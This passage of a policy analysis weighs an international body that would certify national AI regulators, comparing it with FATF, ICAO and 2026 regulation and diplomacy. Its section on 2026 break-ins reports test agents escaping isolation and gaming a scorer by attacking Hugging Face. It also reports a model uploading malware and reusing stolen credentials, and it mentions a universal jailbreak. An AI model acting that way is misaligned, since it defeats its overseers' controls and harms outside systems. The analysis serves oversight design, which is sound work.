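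Regulators have made the least progress with decentralised finance, in which software carries out transactions without a bank or exchange. FATF applies its standards if a person or company controls the software, even secretly. If nobody does, it accepts that the standards can't readily apply. Only four countries require licences for decentralised arrangements, and only two have ever issued one. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a model that thousands of people had downloaded, because there would be no single operator to license or punish.

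Many governments have responded by banning crypto businesses. The share with a full or partial ban rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2026. FATF allows this but warns that a ban requires supervision too, and its reviewers found only six of the 33 countries with bans to be largely compliant. Belmar might similarly hope to get an AI certificate with little effort by prohibiting frontier training. The IAIO would then need to ask who in Belmar could detect a secret training run.

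### Poor countries and powerful ones

FATF's lists consist mostly of poorer countries. In June 2025 they included twelve African countries and only three places in the Global North (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands), according to Insight Threat Intelligence. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left the lists. Morse asks why a country like Fiji, with limited resources and perhaps little financial crime, should have to adopt the full set of laws. People who depend on foreign banks suffer when those banks withdraw. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, though banks also had other reasons to leave, including new capital rules.

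FATF membership doesn't guarantee protection, since FATF has listed one member, Greece, and threatened to suspend another, Turkey. But Morse notes that the United States, even with strong laws, may handle more criminal money than a small country with weak ones because its financial system is so large. Leaked documents have also shown people using American trusts and property to hide money. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* criticises member governments for politicising the lists. They can do this because they make the final decisions at the plenary. An IAIO board on which Arden could vote on its own certificate would invite the same criticism.

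FATF has responded to some of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed how it selects countries for the closer review that can lead to listing. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and gives those it does examine two years to improve instead of one. In June 2026 it also revised its sanctions rules to protect humanitarian aid. The round of reviews that began in late 2025 puts more weight on effectiveness.

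These changes should spare some poor countries, but they have not yet led FATF to put a major financial power on the grey list. The four countries FATF added in 2026 were Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq. The IAIO could also concentrate on the countries that matter most, which for frontier AI would be only a few. It would then spend most of its time auditing the governments best able to resist a bad result.

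## Do the regulators, standards and political support it needs exist?

In 2023 Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon license frontier developers or do something similar, that governments would agree on minimum standards, and that the large markets would join. As of late 2026, Europe and China have regulators with real powers over released models, while the United States and Britain rely mostly on companies' consent. Governments have agreed on very little that an auditor could use, and neither the United States nor China has offered to let outsiders judge its oversight.

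### Who can inspect or stop a developer

The European Union has the strongest law of the four. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and can demand documents and test a model itself, with access that may extend to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

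Foreign developers have the same duties if they put a model on the European market, and they must appoint a representative in the EU. But no developer needs the AI Office's permission to train or release a model, and the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. European officials therefore have little power over a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

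The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states, so an IAIO audit of the 27 national agencies would miss most of the relevant work. It would make more sense to certify the EU as one jurisdiction. The IAIO's auditors would also find a very short enforcement record, because the power to fine is only a few months old.

The US federal government relies on AI companies' cooperation. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. National security agencies could get early access to models with the strongest hacking abilities, but the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).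 An official later told reporters that the framework under the order was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

A second order followed on 29 September, together with an accord between the White House and the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the agreement the executives signed as mainly self-regulation.

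California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, its largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. No state official approves releases, however. California registered outside inspectors in September, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis 2026), he asks what they are inspecting against, since no written standard sets out what a frontier laboratory must do.

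A US president who wanted to stop a model could try export controls or emergency powers, but neither is a licensing system with records an auditor could sample. Foreign customers of American models depend on what happens in America. When two of those models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, no foreign regulator could have restored them. If a country lost its certificate, its foreign customers would be in much the same position for a longer time.

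China's system is closer to a licence for release. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can order a company to suspend its service and can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Later rules cover chatbots that imitate people, AI agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision), and the labelling of AI-generated content.

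The Chinese measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Much of the security assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A Chinese government-backed framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding. The IAIO's auditors would find that the agency can refuse a release, but they would still have to check whether it ever tests for the dangers in the international standard.

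Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has some of the best testers in any government but no legal power over developers. In December 2025 it published a report drawing on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. OpenAI did not have to give the institute access to GPT-5.5, but Gadinis recounts that it did so before launch, and that the institute found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request) and published the result.

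| Jurisdiction | Can officials test a frontier model? | Can they order it off the market? | Must they approve training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | yes, by legal demand | yes | no |
| United States (federal) | if the developer agrees | no general power | no |
| China | yes, for public services it covers | yes | no |
| Britain | if the developer agrees | no general power | no |

None of the four would pass an audit against the three licences that Trager and colleagues sketched, because none requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The EU could probably pass by amending its law. The United States and Britain would have to create a regulator first.

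### The American argument over an agency

There are many proposals for an American regulator. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

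If the second stage arrived, this body would perform part of the role of the licence for developing and deploying a frontier model, because it would control release but not training. But the Council on Foreign Relations says Hassabis left several questions open, including how to fund the body and whether it could demand access to a model. The Council compares industry funding to banks paying agencies to rate the banks' securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members' interests can shift over time.

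The same article predicts that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. This is a good reason to have an international certifier as well. If the IAIO had audited the new body and found it independent and competent, the EU would have a better reason to rely on the body's tests than an assurance from Washington.

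Politicians disagree about how much power an AI agency should have. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet department exists. Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release. The Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

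Gadinis thinks all the proposals are flawed because the president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator for refusing to approve a favoured company's model, or for approving a rival's. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He would instead have an independent private board write the standards and outside auditors check each laboratory against them.

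His plan would suit the IAIO reasonably well, because Trager and colleagues let countries divide the work among several bodies. The plan would still need a law that required developers to submit and gave someone the power to punish them, probably a federal official whom the president could dismiss.

### A rough trial of rating countries

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which rates how well prepared 24 countries are to handle the risks of frontier AI. This is close to a trial run of the IAIO's work. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution.

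The researchers grouped 130 yes-or-no questions under 22 indicators. The questions include whether a regulator has legal powers over AI, whether the country has a channel for reporting incidents, and whether officials have ever suspended an AI product. For each indicator, a country gets a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The grade depends on which conditions the country meets, so many minor measures can't make up for a missing essential one. An S or an A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers chose not to publish an overall score or ranking.

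Like the IAIO, the study leaves out military AI. Its results follow the pattern of aviation and money-laundering reviews, with countries doing better at setting up institutions than at using them:

| Indicator | Countries with an S or an A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research | 11 |
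| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Sharing warnings and running exercises across borders | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

The criteria behind the letters are public, and some are very easy to meet. A country earns an A for its laws if it has at least one of six kinds of AI rule and has opened an investigation of at least one AI product. One of the six kinds is a bill that the government has sent to parliament, so Arden could get an A with a bill that never passed and an investigation that led to no action.

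The criteria for deployment controls have the opposite fault. Both ways to get an A require the authorities to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since January 2024. If Belmar had excellent powers but no offenders, it would get a B at best. Decisions by data-protection authorities also count, so Italy's 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over personal data seems to qualify, although it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The low figure of five countries probably reflects this rule as well as weak regulation.

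An AI certifier would face the same choice. Giving credit for punishment rewards countries with badly behaved companies, but if the certifier ignores punishment, it can't tell a working regulator from an idle one. Simulating a violation might help, for instance by having a cloud customer act suspiciously to see whether the regulator finds out.

The study has other limits as a model. The researchers worked from public documents and made no visits. They recorded "no" wherever they found no evidence, so a government that keeps its test results secret is recorded the same way as one that does no tests. Company documents count towards several indicators, which helps countries with large AI industries even if their regulators did nothing. A single letter grade combines law and practice, whereas FATF rates them separately.

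Even so, the World Internet Conference has shown that researchers from China and the West can write one set of criteria and apply it to both American and Chinese rules, so the IAIO would not have to write its criteria from scratch. Attaching a penalty to the grades would be harder, because governments that don't mind a B in a research report would fight one that reduced their exports.

### What governments have agreed about testing

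A certifier needs standards for models and developers, and separate standards for regulators. Governments have made some progress on the first kind. Ten or so national testing bodies work together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 they reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents, and in February 2026 they published points of consensus on how to run automated evaluations. This technical work helps laboratories conduct tests and report the results, but each government still has to decide what result is too dangerous.

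The science of testing AI systems is also immature. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models soon reach the top of existing benchmarks, that testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards. An international standard could still require every regulator to run certain tests, but it would be premature to set a passing score for all of them.

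A few places have rules on reporting AI incidents, with different deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report. The European code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. The OECD has published a common format for incident reports. Only six of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference study have stable reporting arrangements, so a certifier would be asking most countries to set up new ones. But incident reporting is probably the easiest standard to agree on, because a common form and deadline would reveal few trade secrets and every country would benefit from warnings.

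Jurisdictions have not agreed on thresholds. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, but the model falls below the threshold in California's law. China's measures apply based on what the service does, rather than how much computing power went into it. The 2023 sample standard would have required a licence before the company began training the model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company sets its own.

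Governments have declared broad aims for evaluating AI but have agreed on few specifics. Signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except the sensitive parts, and to create a public repository. The declaration contains no test that a model must pass. Its two official English texts also differ by one important word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where signatories see an urgent need for results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from the same sentence.

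Standards for AI regulators barely exist. No group of governments has agreed on how many qualified staff an AI agency needs, how often it should inspect a data centre, or how quickly it must respond to a violation. ICAO's auditors have 790 questions of this kind. The nearest equivalent for AI is the set of 130 questions in the World Internet Conference study, but more of them are about whether an arrangement exists than about whether it is any good.

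### Four diplomatic initiatives

The September 2026 appeal led by Finland and Norway, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to asking for a certifier. It asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

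Reports differ on how many countries signed the call, but the best figure for the launch is 20 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish text lists 22 leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission and both Finland's president and its prime minister, which leaves 20 countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, since 21 national leaders signed, or another country may have joined overnight, because the call stayed open.

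The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed by 22 September. Depending on how its founders interpret "verification", the proposed institution could audit national regulators, inspect companies or only check measurements. Komaitis objected to this call because he feared a central overseer, but its wording would also allow a modest certifier or even his own network.

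The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is the only one of the four initiatives with a founding treaty. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026. China proposed the organisation in 2025, and the other founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and African and Asian countries. The United States, Britain and the large EU members are not among the founders. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony.

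China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance in AI, and the World Internet Conference report adds beneficial, safe and fair development. Neither description includes a mandate to audit anyone. But the organisation will have members and a headquarters, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith, in their earlier proposal, expected a loose forum of this sort to acquire stronger powers over time. If this one did, there might be two certifiers, and a country could apply to the more lenient one.

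President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). All the governments that signed except France had already backed the September call, so the new supporters were mainly companies.

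The Paris signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent outside evaluation. As in jurisdictional certification, national regulators oversee developers, but nobody checks the regulators. The commitment requires rather little of OpenAI and Anthropic beyond what they already do, because their main national authority has few binding standards. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

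Guterres called for independent oversight and a framework within a year at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He suggested that countries could first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The oversight requirements might become a standard for regulators. Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua.

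The summit also showed what poorer countries want in return. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries without their own a basic level of computing power. Belmar's government would value a share in such a pool more than the right to sell models it doesn't yet make. The founders of a certification scheme could offer such shares as a reward.

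| Initiative | Members or signatories | Absent | Could it audit national regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | possibly, if states create the institution and give it that job |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China and Russia | US, Britain, large EU members | its stated aims don't include audits |
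| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | US, China, Google, Meta | no; it leaves oversight to national authorities |
| Guterres's appeal | none; he addressed all UN members | no state has committed itself | possibly, depending on what "independent oversight" comes to mean |

None of the four includes a trade restriction. Governments have therefore shown some interest in common standards and outside checks, but none in the trade penalty that distinguishes the 2023 proposal from peer review.

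There will be more chances to negotiate. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Unlike the other groups, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a text it disliked.

### American and Chinese interests

The United States has several reasons to want foreign regulators audited. Americans would suffer if a careless developer elsewhere lost control of a dangerous model or released one that helped terrorists. American agencies can test a foreign model once it is public, but they can't inspect the laboratory that trained it. An international rule against selling chips to uncertified countries would also spread the burden of export controls, which the United States now shares with a few allies.

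American companies might benefit too. The EU's AI Office already oversees them in Europe, and other governments may introduce their own tests. If the EU trusted a certified American regulator, a company could go through one full review at home and a shorter one in the EU.

The United States would have to pass the kind of law its administration has avoided this year, and then let foreign auditors inspect its work. Under the June order, national security agencies may do much of the early testing, and they will presumably classify their findings on hacking and biological weapons. An IAIO auditor who asked for files might receive only redacted pages. One solution would be for the agencies to keep the findings secret and show auditors only whether they completed each test and how the developer responded.

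The American government also has little to fear from exclusion at present, because many foreign businesses rely on American models. If Germany or Kenya excluded those models because the United States had no certified regulator, German and Kenyan companies would suffer immediately. The threat would be more credible if buyers had good alternatives from other countries, and the most obvious alternatives are Chinese.

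China's interests are just as mixed. Chinese developers want to sell abroad, where some governments distrust their models. A certificate from a body that the United States didn't control would help reduce that distrust, much as WHO's approval of China's vaccine regulator made it easier for China to export vaccines. China also says it wants a larger part in making global rules, and a reserved seat on the IAIO's board would give it one. Its filing system gives it a better starting point than the United States has.

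The reward China would value most is access to advanced chips, which a certificate alone probably wouldn't provide. Chinese officials could reasonably object to opening their regulator's files to foreign auditors if they still couldn't buy the best hardware. The founders might have to promise China some more access, which American security officials would resist.

China also has an alternative body in Shanghai, with 29 founding countries. If enough of them bought Chinese models, uncertified developers would keep a large market. Open-weight models are even harder to exclude, because customers elsewhere can download them without a sale that customs officers could stop.

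The American and Chinese governments each have a strong interest in the other's regulator, because neither can tell whether the other country's laboratories have secured their most dangerous models against theft. Mutual audits of the regulators would give both governments some reassurance, and would demand much less of them than opening the laboratories themselves. But each may suspect that the other would prepare files for the auditors and keep its important project somewhere else, perhaps in the military programmes that certification leaves out.

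### Must the regulator be independent of the government?

Standards for regulators often require political independence, because a minister who can dismiss the head of an agency can use that power to protect a national champion. But if the IAIO required regulators to be free from ruling-party control, China could not comply without changing its political system. The scheme would then lose one of the two countries it most needs, over a condition that isn't itself about dangerous AI.

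The better argument is that a certificate should cover what the regulator does, not the country's constitution. Auditors could check whether the agency has its own technical staff and a secure budget, whether it has refused or delayed a well-connected company, and whether it records the reasons when a minister overrules it. A one-party state could meet all of these criteria, and a democracy would fail if its agency approved every application.

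The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already requires each country's financial intelligence unit to be operationally independent, meaning that the unit can decide for itself which cases to analyse and what information to pass on. China belongs to FATF and accepts reviews against that standard. None of the 130 questions in the World Internet Conference study is about whether an AI regulator is independent of the government.

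If Gadinis is right that the president controls almost every federal agency since the Supreme Court's decision in June, an American AI regulator would fail a strict test of political independence, as a Chinese one would. A certifier that required independence from China's regulator but not from the American one would have no credibility in most of the world.

Lowering this bar has a drawback. Where the party controls the courts, the press and the regulator, nobody in the country can expose a false record. An engineer who knew that officials had ignored a failed safety test would take a great risk by telling a foreign auditor. The auditors could partly compensate by using evidence the government doesn't control, such as foreign shipping records for chips, their own tests of released models, and interviews with staff who have left the country. They should probably expect more of this evidence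 for any state whose regulator answers directly to its leaders, whatever its political system.

Public trust would suffer too. People in Arden might accept that China's agency tests for biological weapons but still object to a certificate that seemed to endorse its censorship. The IAIO would have to say plainly that it had examined only safety rules. It should also refuse to count the political part of China's security assessment as evidence of safety.

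### The case for starting with a few

Neither Washington nor Beijing is ready, so the practical choice is to wait or begin without them. The obvious candidates to begin are the September signatories, which include the European Commission, Singapore and Canada. The Commission has the only large body of enforceable law on frontier models outside China, and officials from Singapore and Canada already take part in joint testing. The group would also have some influence over hardware, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch already restrict sales of those machines in cooperation with the United States, and are unlikely to use that influence against it.

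The history of accounting rules is mildly encouraging. Gadinis describes how professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. It operated as a club for about 25 years, until the SEC, which regulates the largest capital market, refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a full-time board, separate from the industry, replaced the committee. A group of securities regulators gained a veto over the board's membership in 2009, but no say over its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, but the United States still uses its own.

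The history of international accounting standards shows that a standard can spread across most of the world without America adopting it. It also shows that the regulator of one large market can win reforms by withholding recognition, as the SEC did, and the EU could do the same for AI. But the accountants took 28 years to turn a club into an independent board, and they were setting rules for companies, which is easier than judging governments.

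An early AI group should not begin with trade bans, because without the United States and China it would fall far short of the 60 percent of AI trade that made the strong rule worthwhile in the earlier example. Its members could start by auditing one another and publishing the results. The EU might then reward countries whose regulators had passed by reviewing their developers more quickly, which would not disrupt anyone's supply. Membership would have to be open to any country that met the standard, to satisfy trade law and to keep the group from looking like an alliance against China.

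The strongest objection is that the founders oversee few of the models that could be dangerous. Certifying Iceland's regulator would not protect people from a careless laboratory in California or Hangzhou, and auditors could spend years perfecting their methods in countries with nothing dangerous to inspect. The Americans and Chinese might also find it harder to accept a standard later if Europeans had written it alone, so the founders should leave its numbers open to renegotiation and reserve board seats for both.

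They would still have one serious regulator to practise on, the EU's AI Office, which supervises American models as well as European ones. The Commission also signed the call for verification. Inviting outside auditors to examine the Office's staff, tests and complaint handling would cost little and need no treaty. It would also make it easier for the EU to ask the same of others.

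## Which dangers would certification miss?

Certification would miss some dangers even if every country with a frontier developer held a certificate from the IAIO, the auditors were competent, and certified states refused to trade in AI with the rest. A model could still hurt people before its developer released it or without anyone selling it, and an army could build one outside the scheme. The founders could close some of these gaps with a stricter standard, but others follow from the scheme's design.

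### Harm without a sale

Trade restrictions put pressure on people who want to sell something. Suppose Belmar has no certificate, and a company there trains a model that is good at finding security flaws and posts the weights online for free. Arden can ban products built on the model, and most of its businesses will obey, but a criminal in Arden can still download the weights.

A stricter standard would help with developers in certified countries. The 2023 sample makes an AI firm's licence depend partly on following guidance about sharing models, and the IAIO could turn that guidance into a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. The ban wouldn't bind Belmar, and it might not delay the danger for long, since the open DeepSeek model that American testers examined in April 2026 was only about eight months behind the frontier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road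 ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon match the hacking abilities of the company's internal models.

Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from smaller actors, including through open models. This interest might support a separate agreement on publishing model weights. But several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government would have to put the shared interest ahead of a commercial one.

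Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. Trager and colleagues accept that a determined state can steal a model. A standard can require better security, which makes theft harder, but a trade penalty does little against a thief whose country already has no certificate. They want regulation to cover development as well as release because it may be impossible to prevent all unauthorised use of a model once it exists. In a note, they also suggest that a strict cap on training compute could help manage the risk from unprecedentedly large models. A cap would work against theft because a model that is never trained can't be stolen. But it would have to be lowered regularly as developers learned to do more with less compute.

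An attacker in Belmar doesn't need a large data centre either. A single server with eight data-centre chips can run some of the large open models, and the sample standard licenses only operators with more than 1,000 chips. If someone in Belmar used such a server to attack hospitals in Arden, restricting Belmar's AI exports would mostly punish companies that had nothing to do with the attack. Arden would need better defences and help from Belmar's police, neither of which is part of the design.

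A developer with no foreign customers, such as an investment firm that trains a model only for its own trading, is a less clear case. The import ban wouldn't directly affect the firm, but it would hurt other AI companies in the same country, and they could press the government to regulate the firm. Such a developer escapes trade pressure only if its country has no AI exports worth protecting and already has enough chips or can rent them.

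### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it never intended to release. The models ran with reduced safeguards so that the testers could see their full abilities. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

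The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

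Three other companies reported that their models had entered outside systems during tests. The main difference, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), is that OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, while configuration errors had left Meta's and Anthropic's models connected to it.

| Company | How the models reached the internet | Outside systems they entered | When the public learned of it |
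|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | agents got around the controls meant to isolate them | Hugging Face and an application on another cloud platform | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | tests built by an outside partner were wrongly connected | third parties' systems in four incidents, the first in January 2026 | July and September 2026 |
| Meta | an outside tester, Irregular, made a configuration error | one company's | August 2026 |
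| Google | a test by Irregular was apparently set up wrongly | three companies', in May 2026 | September 2026 |

Meta's explanation comes from a spokesperson's statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's model apparently took no information from the systems it entered. Anthropic's worst case did more damage. Its model wrongly insisted that it was in a simulation and uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic says that 15 systems installed the software, and that the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

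All four developers are American, and any certifying body would want to certify the United States. A trade restriction could not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model. Protection would have depended on how much of OpenAI's testing the American regulator could observe. The 2023 sample standard would have given the regulator advance notice of the training run. It also places security duties on data centres, but these are meant to protect models from attackers, not to protect outsiders from the models, as was needed in July.

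The IAIO could fix much of this by extending the standard to tests. The standard could require developers to keep any model with reduced safeguards off the internet, monitor it while it runs, and be able to stop it quickly. The same duties would have to apply to contractors such as Irregular, which the three licences don't cover. The idea has some political support, since the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned in a letter to Meta about using unreleased models inside a company, even strictly for testing.

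Regulators would also need to know about near misses. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May observations were, and the company restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty to report the May observations could have given a regulator about six weeks to respond before the attack, though its staff might not have understood them any better than OpenAI's did.

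A reporting deadline would have helped in Google's case. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that the company kept the May incidents quiet for months, until a newspaper found out. But a deadline does not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed its January incident, which it discovered only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A good standard would therefore require developers to look for such behaviour continuously.

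After an incident, someone outside the company has to be able to investigate. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers unusually generous access, with six days on its premises and more than a thousand transcripts. But it also chose the period they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs taught models to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work. The IAIO could make such investigations compulsory and let the national regulator decide their scope.

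The United States has relied on courts instead. In November, California sued OpenAI, calling the company a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Trager and colleagues wanted liability alongside licensing. A large judgment might make other developers more careful, but it would come after the harm, and a court might take years to reach it.

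### When the army is a customer

The scheme leaves out military AI because its authors expected companies to lead and arms control to be slow. Events in 2026 support the first expectation, since the models that broke into other people's systems all belonged to companies. But companies now supply armies too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out because Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had set those limits as terms for a commercial model, and no certificate for civilian AI would have covered them.

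The civilian regulator will already have examined any commercial model that an army later buys, so dual use doesn't entirely remove the distinction between civilian and military AI. But that examination wouldn't cover further training the army pays for, for instance to make the model better at breaking into networks. A developer could also move a project under the defence ministry's direct control halfway through. The project would then stop being civilian under the 2023 definition, even though the engineers and chips stayed the same.

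Shared data centres create a similar problem for auditors. If Arden's licensed data centres declared fewer chips than its buyers had received, Arden could say that the rest were in military use, and the IAIO would have no right to check.

Stricter rules could narrow this gap. The IAIO could require a licence for every frontier model that a company trains in a commercial data centre, whoever the customer is. It could also ask each state to declare how many chips it had set aside for military and intelligence work, without disclosing what they were used for, though some states would refuse to give even the number. If the number was small, the certificate would still cover most of what mattered in the country, but if it was half the total, other governments would know how little they could infer from the certificate.

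The design does not cover laboratories run by the military, which may be the most dangerous kind. Trager and colleagues write that competition between militaries can become much more severe than competition between firms, and that states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They hope that methods tested on civilian AI, including chip tracking, will later help with military agreements. Until such agreements exist, a country could keep its certificate while its military took risks that its regulator would forbid a company to take.

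### Years between audits

The IMO audits each of its members about once every seven years. FATF plans to finish its current round of reviews in six years; the previous round took about ten. ICAO has no fixed interval. It audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, and in 2023 the country was still waiting for its next audit.

AI changes too fast for intervals like these. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Six years at that rate means twelve doublings, or about 4,000 times as much computing power, and seven years means about 16,000 times as much. Growth may well slow, but a regulator that was competent at the start of such a period could be incompetent by the end.

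Test results become outdated even faster. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat, appeared in a paper in May 2026. By the time of the attack in July, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. That left little of the test for later models to fail, although a single model might not reliably solve all 700.

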